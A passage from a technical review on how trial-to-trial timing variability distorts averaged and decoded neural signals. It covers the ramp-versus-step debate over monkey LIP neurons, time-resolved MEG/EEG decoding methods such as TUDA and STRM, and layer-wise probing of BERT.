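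These checks support RIDE's use for comparing conditions, but they do not rule out a false peak within each condition. If alignment adds the same 2 SD to both, the difference between them is still zero. Random mixing also gives the two sets the same noise level and signal strength. Real groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers, may differ in both, and alignment could then inflate one average more than the other. To test for a false peak, a researcher would run the whole procedure on signal-free recordings with the same noise and number of trials, and compare the resulting peak's height with that of the peak in the real data.

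Researchers can also look for jitter without aligning the trials. Ouyang and colleagues plotted the voltages from one participant's raw trials in the face-recognition task as an image, with the trials stacked in order of button-press reaction time. The timing of the late component varied from row to row and tended to follow the reaction time. No trial had been shifted, so alignment could not have produced the pattern.

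## Ramps or steps in the neurons of deciding monkeys

Woody's filter and RIDE look for a response of much the same shape in every trial, but neuroscientists who study decision-making disagree about the shape itself. While a monkey makes a decision, the firing rate of certain neurons in its brain, averaged over trials, climbs gradually. Since 2015, two groups have argued over whether the rate in a single trial also climbs gradually or jumps once, at a moment that differs from trial to trial.

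### Firing rates that climb during a decision

In the random-dot task, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots. Some drift together to the left or right, the rest move at random, and the monkey reports the common direction by looking at one of two targets. The experimenter controls the difficulty by changing the coherence, the percentage of dots that move together. At 0% coherence, the monkey can only guess.

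The neurons in dispute lie in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that helps plan eye movements. Each responds to one region of the visual scene, its response field, and experimenters usually place one of the targets there. They count the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other neurons. At 20 spikes per second, a neuron produces about six irregularly timed spikes in 300 ms, so researchers average over many trials to see how the rate changes.

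The averaged rate begins to reflect the motion about 200 ms after the dots start moving. The rate then rises if the monkey will choose the target in the response field and falls if the monkey will choose the other target, with a steeper slope when coherence is higher. Just before an eye movement to the target in the response field, the rate reaches about the same level on easy and hard trials.

These features match the drift-diffusion model of decisions, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound. In each short interval Δt, the total x changes by

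Δx = μ·Δt + noise with variance σ²·Δt

where the drift μ depends on the coherence and direction of the motion. Until the bound comes into play, the total at time t has a mean of μt and a variance of σ²t. Averaging over trials keeps the slope and cancels the noise, even though the noise is what makes the monkey choose differently, and at different speeds, on identical trials. The averaged ramp therefore agrees with the model without testing its random part, and it agrees equally well with steps at scattered times.

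### The case for steps

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, compared the two accounts on the spikes of single trials. They used 40 LIP neurons whose averages ramped. The monkeys had watched the dots for 500 to 1,000 ms and then waited another 500 ms before they could respond. The researchers fitted two models to each neuron:

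- In the ramping model, the rate follows a random walk with a drift that depends on the coherence. If the rate reaches an upper bound, it stays there for the rest of the trial.
- In the stepping model, the rate starts at an intermediate level and jumps once, to a higher or a lower level. The coherence affects both the chance of a jump up and the time of the jump.

Both models generate spikes at random at the current rate (a Poisson process), and neither fit used the monkey's choices.

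When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials on the step times that the stepping model inferred, the average firing rate was flat before and after the step. They recognised that this did not rule out ramps. Aligning trials on an inferred step can create a step in the average, much as aligning noise on its maximum creates a peak.

The main evidence came from comparing the two models by the deviance information criterion (DIC), a score that improves when a model gives the observed spikes a higher probability and worsens when the model is more flexible. The stepping model scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons. Among neurons where the scores differed by more than 10, which researchers commonly regard as strong support, the stepping model was better for 25 and the ramping model for 6.

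The stepping model also reproduced how the variance of the spike counts changed over time, with an R² of 0.40, while the ramping model had an R² of −0.49, a worse fit than a constant. The direction of the inferred step predicted the monkey's choice better than the number of spikes did.

Latimer and colleagues left open the possibility that the brain makes decisions gradually. If different neurons step at different times within the same trial, their combined activity can still ramp. Alternatively, other brain areas may accumulate the evidence and pass only the result to LIP. Recordings from one neuron at a time could not distinguish between these possibilities.

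### How the ramping model affected the verdict

In *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) drew on experiments in which monkeys respond as soon as they have decided. If LIP neurons stepped at the end of the decision, their firing rates on slow trials should stay at a neutral level until shortly before the response. Instead, the average firing rates on these trials climb throughout.

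They also cited a task in which the monkey sees a sequence of shapes, each counting as evidence for one of two targets. LIP neurons adjust their rates after each shape by an amount that depends on the evidence. If these adjustments were averages of single steps, later shapes should have less effect, because more of the neurons would already have stepped. Their effect did not shrink in this way.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on “single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”*, replied that they had claimed only that stepping gave a better statistical description of the spikes they analysed. The reply is fair, but it means we can learn less from their result about how LIP neurons behave during decisions in general, and it doesn't answer the objection that the comparison itself was biased.

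Shadlen and colleagues based that objection on the monkey's accuracy, which was no better after 1,000 ms of dots than after 500 ms. The monkey had evidently used only part of the display, an estimated 70 to 310 ms. If the accumulation can start at any point in a trial that lasts up to a second, a 70 ms ramp looks much like a step at a random time. The stepping model could place its jump at whatever time best fit the spikes, but the ramping model had to start its ramp at the same time in every trial.

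Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a second problem. The ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one, so when strong evidence favoured the other target, its rate kept falling until the simulated neuron was almost silent. The average rate of the real neurons on such trials drops quickly and then levels off at about 10 spikes per second. Every late spike therefore counted heavily against the ramping model, while the stepping model could set its lower level to 10.

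Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this by simulating neurons that followed the ramping model. The comparison correctly favoured ramps in all but one of the simulated datasets. They then added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, which left the dynamics unchanged, and the comparison strongly favoured steps. The original researchers had also checked their method on simulated ramps, but their simulation could not produce the late spikes that caused the error.

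The results for the 40 neurons are consistent with this diagnosis. In the stepping fits, nine neurons had a lower level below 2 spikes per second, so the missing bound should have mattered little for them. The model comparison favoured ramps for five of those nine, but for only four of the other 31. The missing bound also explains the ramping model's poor score on variance. The fits kept the average from falling to zero by mixing trials at the upper bound with nearly silent ones, which produced a large variance.

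Latimer and colleagues had also analysed 16 neurons from an experiment in which the monkeys responded when ready, and steps described 12 of the neurons better than ramps did. Shadlen and colleagues objected that the neurons had been selected from a set of 54, and that only ten of the 16 ramped in the usual way. Zylberberg and Shadlen reanalysed the 16 after randomly deleting spikes to remove the constant background rate. Five neurons switched from steps to ramps and one switched the other way, which left eight neurons better described by steps and eight by ramps.

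In *No cause for pause* (2017), Latimer, Huk and Pillow directly fitted a ramping model with a baseline, and the ramping and stepping models each fitted roughly half the neurons better. They still defended steps on two grounds. The stepping model still fitted better when they used only an early part of each trial, and many of the neurons that switched to ramps had never had typical ramps in their averages. The second point weakens their own case, because they had chosen the 40 neurons for their ramping averages.

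*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski, 2019) changed the models in two further ways. The stepping model still did better when a more flexible account of spiking replaced the Poisson assumption. The two models again did about equally well when the ramping model had a non-zero baseline and a curved relationship between its hidden variable and the firing rate. For many neurons, however, the ramping model's fitted random walk was so noisy that its path could change very quickly, which makes it hard to say how such a ramp differs from a step.

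The problem extends beyond these two models. Chandrasekaran, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2018), in *Brittleness in model selection analysis of single neuron firing rates*, simulated data from one theory with small departures from the model being tested, such as a slightly different distribution, a second signal mixed in, or parameters that drifted over time. Model comparison could then favor a model from the rival theory. They found signs of the same departures in recordings from monkeys. A large difference in DIC indicates which of two specific models is closer to the data, but both may be wrong in ways that affect the answer.

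Dopamine recordings in mice show how much ambiguity can remain after researchers sort trials by behaviour. Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues (2021), in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity*, trained mice to wait at least 3.3 seconds after a cue before licking for juice, and measured dopamine neuron activity with a fluorescent protein. The averaged signal rose steeply before early licks and slowly before late ones, and reached nearly the same level in both cases. They also fitted a model to single trials in which the signal depends on the percentage of the wait that has passed, and this model also contained a ramp.

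Steps could produce all of this. Suppose that in every trial the signal jumps once by an amount b, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere between the cue and the lick. For trials with a lick at time T, the average at time t is then b·t/T, which rises steeply for early licks and slowly for late ones, and always ends at b. The fitted model can't distinguish ramps from steps either, because it uses one curve for all trials and so estimates an average at each percentage of the wait.

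### Recording many neurons in the same trial

The refitting reduced the share of neurons better described by steps than by ramps from about three-quarters to about half, which mainly showed how much the share depends on the models. A few spikes per trial contain too little information to show whether a neuron's rate ramped or stepped. When a neuron's rate doubles from 10 to 20 spikes per second, the expected count in a 50 ms window rises from half a spike to one. For 19 similar neurons, the expected count rises from 9.5 to 19, and random variation is only three or four spikes if the neurons' noise is independent.

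Recording 19 similar neurons at once was difficult. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) explains that response fields in LIP have almost no anatomical order, so an electrode rarely picks up many neurons that share one. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, overcame this with Neuropixels probes, which record many neurons at once. In eight sessions with two monkeys, they recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time. Going by the percentages they reported, 9 to 34 neurons per session had response fields over the target on the side opposite the recording.

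They reduced the population to a single number at each moment, the weighted sum

S(t) = w₁·r₁(t) + w₂·r₂(t) + … 

where rₙ is the firing rate of neuron n and wₙ is a weight that stays fixed over time. To find the weights, they used regression to approximate, in each trial that ended in a choice of that target, a straight line from −1 to +1. The line ran from 200 ms after the motion began until 50 ms before the eye movement.

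The regression was fitted to ramps, but with one fixed weight per neuron it cannot produce a separate line for each trial. Steinemann and colleagues also obtained the signal in two ways that involve no ramp. One used the weighted combination of neurons that accounted for the most variation in the population (44% on average), and the other used a plain average of the neurons with response fields over the target. All three methods gave similar traces for the same trial. The traces wandered up and down and spread apart over time, and only their averages rose smoothly.

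The researchers then tested whether the signal wandered as it would in a diffusion process. They took 5,927 trials with a coherence of 0% or 3.2% and sampled the signal at six points over 300 ms. The variance across trials grew with time, but more slowly towards the end, as it should if the signal has an upper bound. After they adjusted for variance from other sources, using one free parameter, the correlations between earlier and later samples were close to those of a random walk.

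This result rules out some alternatives, but a signal that steps can have exactly the same variance and correlations as a random walk. Suppose that the signal starts at 0 and jumps once to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that F(t) is the share of trials that have jumped by time t. The variance at t is F(t). The covariance between an earlier time s and a later time t is F(s), because only trials that have jumped by s contribute. For a random walk, the variance is σ²t and the covariance is σ²s. If the jump times are spread evenly over the window, F(t) is proportional to t, and both processes have a correlation of √(s/t). This may be why Latimer, Huk and Pillow found that a test based on covariance did not reliably separate ramps from steps in their data.

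The correlations do provide evidence against a population in which each neuron steps at its own time towards a choice the brain made at the outset. The summed activity of many such neurons would rise or fall smoothly in each trial, and the correlation between any two times would be close to 1. For a random walk, the correlation between 100 and 300 ms after accumulation begins is 0.58.

Only the traces themselves could provide evidence against all the neurons jumping together. Their wandering looks nothing like a single jump, though some of it must be spiking noise. A more direct test would be whether a histogram of S(t) midway through the window has separate peaks or only one.

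Steinemann and colleagues also predicted the monkey's choice from the population's spikes, as accurately as from a simulated drift-diffusion signal whose parameters were matched to the monkeys' choices and response times. Weights fitted to activity at 450 ms worked nearly as well at other times, which supports treating the decision as a single quantity. The gradual rise in accuracy over the trial is weaker evidence of accumulation, since steps at different times on different trials would produce it too.

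Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, regard the recordings as strong evidence for drift-diffusion in the population as a whole. They accept that individual neurons could still act differently, but doubt that this would matter for behaviour. Lee, Tsunada and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, show that such a mix is possible by simulating a circuit whose total activity climbs steadily while some neurons appear to step and others to ramp.

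Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, avoided choosing between two preset models. They recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, while monkeys judged whether a checkerboard contained more red or green squares. In their model, a hidden decision variable x moves like a ball on a landscape Φ(x) with random pushes:

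rate of change of x = −D·(slope of Φ at x) + √(2D)·noise

where D sets the strength of the noise. Each neuron has its own tuning function, a curve that converts x into a firing rate. The fit determines the landscape, the noise and the tuning functions from the spikes, without fixing the shapes of the curves in advance.

The fits converged for 184 of 216 neurons, and nearly all had landscapes of the same form, with an almost even slope down towards the correct choice and a barrier before the wrong one. The variable therefore moved fairly smoothly towards correct choices, and errors occurred only when noise pushed it over the barrier. However, the fits assumed Poisson spiking and a single hidden variable, and the premotor cortex may work differently from LIP.

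Genkin and colleagues conclude that neurons share the same dynamics but differ in their tuning, which offers another explanation for the mixture of stepping and ramping neurons in the earlier fits. If x moved gradually, a neuron with a shallow tuning function would ramp with it, while one with a steep tuning function would change its rate abruptly as x passed the steep part of the curve.

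## Decoding brain activity without fixed timing

The researchers who debated LIP knew which neurons to follow, but recordings of the human brain from outside the skull mix the activity of huge numbers of neurons. Because nobody knows in advance which combination of sensors carries particular information, researchers train a classifier to find it, usually a separate one for each moment of the trial. This is almost the same as training a separate probe for each layer, and it has the same problem when trials differ in timing.

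### One decoder for each moment

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's weak magnetic fields with sensors around the head. In *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) illustrate the standard analysis with an experiment in which a person looks at blue circles and red squares. The researcher takes the sensor readings from one moment, say 100 ms after each picture appears, trains a classifier on some of the trials to tell circles from squares, and tests it on the others. Repeating this for every moment gives a curve of accuracy against time. The recordings usually include a short period before the picture appears, when accuracy should stay at chance.

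If the information is a number, such as the angle of a line, a regression replaces the classifier. Let xᵢₜ be the sensor readings on trial i at time t, and yᵢ the number to recover. Then

yᵢ = xᵢₜ · vₜ + noise

where the weights vₜ say how much each sensor counts. The weights may change from one moment to the next, but at any one moment they are the same for every trial. If we read t as a layer, i as an input and x as the activations, the formula describes a linear probe at each layer.

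In their demonstration, Grootswagers and colleagues average the trials in groups of four to reduce noise before they train the classifier. When timing varies between trials, this averaging mixes different stages of processing. When half the trials have passed from one stage to the next, only one group in eight has all its trials at the same stage.

### Training at one time and testing at another

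A curve of decoding accuracy over time shows when information is present, but not whether the brain carries it in the same pattern throughout. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) proposes testing the decoder trained at each moment on every other moment too. The results form a matrix with a row for each training time and a column for each testing time, and its diagonal is the ordinary accuracy curve.

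If one pattern of activity persists, a decoder trained at any moment while it lasts works at all the others, and the matrix contains a square of high accuracy. If the information passes through a series of patterns, each decoder works only near its own training time, so high accuracy stays close to the diagonal. King and Dehaene give an example of each from experiments on hearing. After four identical sounds, decoders could detect from about 100 to 400 ms whether the fifth was different, but each worked only briefly. The brain's later response to an unusual melody produced a square.

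Researchers can make the same matrix for layers. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a probe trained on layer 10 can run on the activations at layer 20. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tested probes from one block of layers on another in this way.

Jitter can make a brief pattern look like a square in the matrix. Suppose each trial contains a state lasting 100 ms, whose midpoint varies around 500 ms with an SD of 100 ms. About 24% of trials are in this state at 400 ms, and a different 24% are in it at 600 ms. Given enough trials, a decoder trained at 400 ms learns the right pattern. If it is correct on 95% of the trials in the state and guesses on the rest, it scores 61% at 600 ms, where chance is 50%. A researcher would conclude that the pattern lasted at least 200 ms, although it lasted only 100 ms in each trial. King and Dehaene also simulated jitter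 and found that it smoothed the matrix both horizontally and vertically.

Jitter can also make a few states look like many. Suppose every trial switches abruptly from pattern A to pattern B, which is at right angles to A, and we use the difference-of-averages decoder from the discussion of probes. When 10% of the trials have switched, the decoder points along 0.9·A + 0.1·B. When half have switched, it points exactly between A and B, and when 90% have switched, it points along 0.1·A + 0.9·B. The early and late decoders have a cosine of only 0.22, while the halfway decoder has a cosine of 0.78 with each. An analyst could easily mistake the halfway blend for a third state, or for one moment in a continuously evolving code.

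*Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (2025), a study of people listening to speech, interprets a diagonal pattern in the decoding matrix as the sign of a code that changes over time. Such a code would let the brain hold on to several successive speech sounds without mixing them up. Jitter widens the band around the diagonal, so it is a poor explanation for a narrow band, but it could still make an abrupt succession of patterns look gradual.

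Vidaurre, Myers and colleagues (2018) simulated both effects together in *Temporally Unconstrained Decoding Reveals Consistent but Time-Varying Stages of Stimulus Processing*. Each of their 200 trials passed through the same five states in the same order, but the durations varied, so the timing differences between trials grew as the trials went on. The standard matrix was sharp at the start and became increasingly blurred, and sorting the decoders by similarity suggested many more than five patterns.

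Vidaurre and colleagues treat the apparent growth in persistence as an artefact, arguing that the states last equally long throughout. However, the average durations they list rise from 0.2 seconds for the first state to 0.6 seconds for the fifth, so some of the growth is real. The surplus of apparent patterns doesn't depend on whether the durations are equal.

### Letting each trial choose its decoder

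Temporally unconstrained decoding analysis (TUDA), the method that Vidaurre and colleagues propose, replaces the decoder for each moment with a small set of K decoders shared by all trials. Each trial can switch between them at its own times. If wₖ holds the weights of decoder k, then

yᵢ = xᵢₜ · (sum over k of γᵢₜₖ · wₖ) + noise

where γᵢₜₖ is the probability that decoder k is active on trial i at time t. The index i on γ is the whole difference from the standard method. Two trials can now use different decoders at the same moment, and the same decoder at different moments.

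Left entirely free, γ could jump to whichever decoder happened to fit the noise best. TUDA discourages this with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each trial moves through a series of unobserved states and that the next state depends only on the present one. Here the states are the decoders. A transition matrix Θ contains the probability Θₗₖ of passing from decoder l to decoder k between one time point and the next, so that before taking account of the data at time t, the model expects

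probability of k at time t = sum over l of Θₗₖ · (probability of l at time t − 1)

A further set of probabilities, πₖ, describes which decoder is active at the start of a trial.

The estimation begins with the standard method and frees the timing only at the end:

1. Fit an ordinary decoder vₜ at every time point, using all trials.
2. Test every decoder at every other time. Let e(t, u) be the squared error of decoder vₜ on the data from time u, added up over trials. The distance between the decoders from t and u is D(t, u) = e(t, u) + e(u, t), which is small when each works well at the other's time.
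3. Group the decoders into K clusters according to these distances, and take a representative of each cluster as a first version of w₁ to wK.
4. Refine these K decoders by alternating between two tasks, finding the times at which each decoder works best and refitting its weights to those times. All trials still have to use the same decoder at the same time.
5. Fix the weights. Now let the timing differ between trials, and estimate γ and Θ in turn until they stop changing.

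Step 5 relies on the forward–backward algorithm, a standard tool for hidden Markov models. For each trial it first works out how well each decoder predicts the known stimulus at each time. With normally distributed noise of variance σ², the fit of decoder k is proportional to exp(−squared error / 2σ²). The forward pass then combines this fit with everything earlier in the trial:

forward(t, k) = fit(t, k) · sum over l of forward(t − 1, l) · Θₗₖ

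It starts from πₖ · fit(1, k). The backward pass starts from 1 at the end of the trial and brings in the evidence from later times:

backward(t, l) = sum over k of Θₗₖ · fit(t + 1, k) · backward(t + 1, k)

γᵢₜₖ is the product of forward(t, k) and backward(t, k), scaled to sum to 1 over the K decoders. The new estimate of Θ is computed from how often the trials seem to pass between each pair of decoders.

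The transition matrix limits the effect of noise. In an example with two decoders, trials pass from the first to the second with a probability of 5% per time point and never return. The forward pass has so far given decoder 2 a probability of 10%. At the next time point, its squared error is σ² and that of decoder 1 is 4σ², which makes the data about 4.5 times more likely under decoder 2. The probability of decoder 2 rises to 43%, which is not yet enough for a switch. A second time point with the same errors raises it to 79%. A single good fit due to chance therefore has little effect, but a few in a row can still move the estimated switch.

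### Oriented gratings and reaction times

Vidaurre and colleagues applied TUDA to MEG recordings of ten people, who each took part in two sessions. At the start of each block, participants memorised the angle of a line. They then saw a stream of striped patches, called gratings, at 16 different orientations and pressed a button whenever one matched the memorised angle. Each grating lasted 100 ms, a new one appeared about every 650 ms, and a session contained 3,840 of them. The main decoding target was the relative angle, the difference in angle between the grating and the memorised line, and the regression predicted its sine and cosine.

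The researchers fitted each session separately with three, four, five and six decoders, and they report that fewer than six were enough. With the sensor data compressed to 48 components, each decoder has 96 weights. The standard method needs a decoder for each of about 150 time points, or about 14,400 weights, whereas five shared decoders need 480. But TUDA also has to estimate when each decoder is active in each of thousands of trials.

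The decoders' start and end times varied between trials by hundreds of milliseconds. This suggested a simpler explanation for the results of an earlier study, which had analysed the same recordings with the standard matrix. In that study, decoding worked best near the diagonal but also generalised well beyond it, as if the brain used a changing code and a stable one side by side. A single pattern whose onset varied between trials would produce the same matrix. Other brain areas could also use such a pattern more easily, because they would not need to change how they read the signal from moment to moment.

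When the timing could vary between trials, about five decoders predicted the angle better than the standard method, and orders of magnitude better than the same number of decoders with fixed timing. This comparison is hard to trust because TUDA needs the true angle to determine which decoder is active, even on trials held out for testing. Picking the decoder that best fits a known answer is a large advantage. If five useless decoders each guess at random between two options, at least one is right 97% of the time. The transition matrix limits which decoder can be picked, but some of this advantage remains.

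Vidaurre and colleagues tried to correct for the bias by shuffling the angles across trials, scoring the model on the shuffled data and subtracting this baseline from the real score. By their description, though, they kept the timings inferred from the true angles. Timings fitted to the shuffled angles would have raised the baseline, so the correction was probably too small. They also tested TUDA without the bias by giving every held-out trial the decoder most often active at that moment in the training trials, but this discards the timing differences that the method is meant to capture.

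Reaction times, which the model did not use, are better evidence that the estimated timings are real and not just noise. Using only trials with a button press, the researchers removed the influence of the relative angle, which might affect both the response and the decoders. The estimated timings then predicted the reaction times of people whose data was not used to fit the prediction (p < 0.001). In an example session, the same sequence of decoders accompanied fast and slow responses, but ran about 250 ms earlier for the fast ones.

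It is less certain what the timings track, because the sensors that carried the relative angle lay over motor and frontal areas. Some of the states may reflect preparation of the movement rather than the judgement before it. The researcher also chooses the number of states, K, and the model divides each trial into that many, so using five states doesn't show that the brain goes through five stages.

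### Decoders learned before the timing is free

TUDA estimates its weights under the constraint that all trials switch at the same time, and never revises them. Woody's filter also starts from a blurred template, but rebuilds it after every round of alignment. Vidaurre and colleagues note that they could have estimated everything at once, but chose separate steps to keep the results comparable with standard decoding.

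Suppose that, in the earlier example, a state A comes before the brief state B and a state C comes after it, with all three patterns at right angles. At 500 ms, when B is most common, 38% of the trials are in B and 31% are in each of the others. A difference-of-averages decoder fitted at that moment would achieve 66% of the possible separation on trials in B and 53% on trials in A or C. It would hardly distinguish B from its neighbours, and the last step of TUDA depends on that distinction.

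A state that never dominates could fail to get its own decoder. Its trials would then go to whichever blend fitted them best, which would shift the estimated switching times. The method should work best when jitter is small compared with the length of the states, because nearly all trials then agree at some moments. Unfortunately, standard decoding also does the least harm in that case.

Higgins, Vidaurre and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporally resolved multivariate pattern analysis for M/EEG*, removed this restriction. Their model, STRM, also turns the regression round, so that it predicts the recording from the stimulus. When trial i is in state k at time t,

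xᵢₜ = yᵢ · Wₖ + noise with covariance Σₖ

The rows of Wₖ show how the stimulus changes the signal at each sensor, which makes them easier to interpret than a decoder's weights. The fit begins by giving the K states equal shares of every trial. It then alternates between estimating the timing and estimating the patterns, so better timing leads to sharper patterns, which in turn improve the timing.

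To limit overfitting, STRM also fixes the order of the states. Every trial begins in state 1 and, at each time point, either stays in its current state or moves to the next one. STRM therefore assumes an orderly sequence, whereas TUDA found a strong one even though its transition matrix allowed any order.

Higgins and colleagues tested STRM on MEG recordings of 22 people who looked at eight different images. For held-out trials, they estimated the timing from the recording, without using the label. STRM was only modestly more accurate than a standard moment-by-moment decoder of the same kind, and the improvement came at later times, when trials should be less well aligned. Accuracy levelled off at about ten states. A standard decoder that used a window of neighbouring time points did slightly but significantly better than STRM. In EEG data from 23 people who collected rewards in a foraging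 game, the methods did not differ significantly.

These small gains make it seem even more likely that the very large gain reported for TUDA came from using the answer to choose the timings. The new test may instead understate the gain. Higgins and colleagues estimated the timing of held-out trials with a separate regression at each time point, which again uses the same weights for all trials, and they acknowledge that this step may add error.

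Longer reaction times went with later entry into every state from the third onwards, and the effect grew towards the later states. Brain rhythms just before an image appeared also affected timing, but only at particular stages. Strong alpha waves over visual areas delayed the move from state 4 to state 5, roughly when information about the image spread beyond the visual cortex. In the foraging game, participants who had waited longer for a reward entered states 2 and 3 sooner, while high recent rewards delayed states 5 and 6. Estimation noise alone could not easily explain why different factors shift the timing of different stages.

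STRM cannot show whether brain activity changes in steps, because it allows only one state at a time and would represent even a gradual change as a series of abrupt steps. Higgins and colleagues suggest that errors near the boundaries between states may be one reason the simpler window method performed as well as STRM.

### How latency correction changes a classifier

TUDA and STRM leave the recordings as they are and estimate when each trial changes state. In *Assessing the influence of latency variability on EEG classifiers*, Li, Sommer and colleagues (2024) instead corrected the timing with RIDE, then measured how this affected a classifier. They used EEG from 194 people who had learned 12 faces. On each trial, a first face appeared, followed by one of the learned faces, which was the same as the first in the primed condition and different in the unprimed condition. EEGNet, a small neural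 network, had to classify each single trial as primed or unprimed.

The researchers corrected the data in four steps and trained the network afresh after each one:

| Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | 75% |
| 1. Central waveform C only, without S and R | 71% |
| 2. Jitter within each condition removed | 77% |
| 3. Latency difference between conditions removed | 69% |
| 4. Participants aligned and amplitudes equalised | no significant change |

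The second step of the correction gives the classifier part of the answer, because it uses each trial's condition. It shifts all of a person's primed trials to the typical latency for primed faces, and all the unprimed trials to the typical latency for unprimed ones. Before the correction, a late response could come from either condition, but afterwards its latency depends on its label. Nobody could prepare a new trial of unknown type in this way. Li and colleagues interpret the rise from 71% to 77% as showing how much jitter lowers a classifier's accuracy, but the label information may account for some of it.

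The third step removes this clue by moving both conditions to a common latency, and accuracy falls to 69%, slightly below its level before any alignment. So most of the benefit of removing jitter may have come from making the difference in latency easier to detect. To measure how much accuracy the procedure creates by itself, one could shuffle the condition labels within each person, run the whole correction and train the classifier on the result.

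The third step cleared up a puzzle in the train-and-test matrix. In the original data, decoders trained on one part of the trial scored below chance when tested on another, meaning they consistently confused the two conditions. King and Dehaene had listed such reversals among the field's open questions. In the face data, removing jitter did not eliminate the reversals, but they disappeared once the two conditions had the same latency.

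A short derivation explains why. Suppose both conditions evoke the same waveform s(t), but the unprimed response comes later by a small delay δ. The difference between them is

s(t) − s(t − δ) ≈ δ · (slope of s at t)

The primed response minus the unprimed one is positive while the waveform rises and negative while it falls. A decoder trained on the rise learns that a higher voltage means "primed", so it mislabels the two conditions during the fall. A reversal that looks like a change in the neural code can therefore come from a single response that is slightly slower in one condition. A delay doesn't explain every difference in the real data, since the unprimed response remained larger and broader after the correction.

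### Finding stages without decoding the stimulus

John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed a related hidden Markov method to find the stages of a mental task, such as taking in a problem, working on it and responding. Its states are patterns of brain activity, whereas those in TUDA and STRM are relationships between activity and a stimulus. Higgins and colleagues argue that Anderson's method is therefore good at detecting large changes, such as the shift from perception to response, but less sensitive to subtle differences between images.

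The method uses a hidden semi-Markov model, which treats durations more realistically. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, a state that continues with probability q at each time point lasts exactly d time points with probability

qᵈ⁻¹ · (1 − q)

In an ordinary Markov model, the most likely duration of a state is always the shortest possible one, d = 1 time step. A semi-Markov model gives each state its own distribution of durations, which can peak at, say, 200 ms.

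Fincham, Lee and Anderson (2019), in *Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states*, tested the method on brain scans from a task in which they knew when one part ended and the next began. The method located these boundaries accurately. Such checks are rare in this field because the true timing is usually unknown. But boundaries built into a task are probably easier to find than shifts from one thought to the next.

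A more recent version, the hidden multivariate pattern method, detects brief events instead of lasting states. Weindel, van Maanen and Borst (2024), in *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series*, describe each event by a pattern across sensors and each interval between events by a probability distribution. The method estimates both from all trials together, then uses them to recover the time of each event on each trial.

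The method assumes that events follow one another in sequence. *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram* (2025) applies it to perceptual decisions and acknowledges that the solution cannot account for every event in the EEG, because some components overlap within a trial. The assumption is especially problematic when people do two tasks at once. *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* (2026) therefore fits the model only to trials in which the second task began 1,200 ms after the first. By then participants had almost always finished the first task, since 95% of their responses to it came within 840 ms.

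## Stages assigned to fixed layers, from BERT to current language models

Researchers who look for stages in transformers usually assign each stage to the same range of layers for every input, whereas hidden Markov methods let each trial enter a stage at its own time. Well-known examples come from 2019, when most work of this kind focused on BERT, a transformer from Google that reads a whole sentence at once.

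### Two ways to place a task in BERT

Older language software typically worked as a pipeline, in which each program used the output of the one before. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers go through similar steps. They trained classifiers to recover the result of each step from BERT's activations, without changing BERT.

Their first measure starts from a classifier that can use all the layers. For each word or phrase, it receives a weighted mixture of the vectors h₀ to h_L, where h₀ is the vector before any layer has run:

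mixture = s₀·h₀ + s₁·h₁ + … + s_L·h_L

Training sets the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Each task has its own weights, but every input shares them. The task's centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

centre of gravity = sum over l of l · s_l

For the second measure, they trained a series of classifiers, of which number l can use only layers 0 to l. The gain Δ_l is the score of classifier l minus the score of classifier l − 1. The expected layer weights each layer by its gain:

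expected layer = (sum over l of l · Δ_l) / (sum over l of Δ_l)

If the score is plain accuracy and each example changes at most once, from wrong to right, the gains form the histogram of transition depths that the cumulative-distribution result describes, and the expected layer is the mean of that histogram. Classifier l can still use all the earlier layers, so the score need not drop when information appears briefly and then fades.

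On average, the tasks came out in the order of the traditional pipeline:

1. Part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on.
2. Parsing, which works out how the words of a sentence fit together.
3. Named entity recognition, which finds people, places, organisations and dates.
4. Semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom.
5. Coreference, which finds expressions that refer to the same thing.

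The two measures put these tasks at quite different depths. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reports that in the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The two can differ because a layer that adds no new information can still get a large weight if it presents old information in a convenient form. Even on average, then, the depth at which BERT does parsing depends on the measure used.

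The expected layer also leaves out every example that is already right at layer 0. For part-of-speech tagging, that is 89% of examples, since most words can be tagged well enough without the rest of the sentence. The early position of tagging in the pipeline is therefore based on at most 11% of examples.

### An expected layer where nothing happens

Like any mean, the expected layer can fall where there are few cases or none. Suppose a model solves two tasks, A and B, in each of 100 sentences, and each solution appears abruptly at the layer shown:

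| Task | Sentences 1–60 | Sentences 61–100 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | layer 2 | layer 17 | 8 |
| B | layer 7 | layer 7 | 7 |

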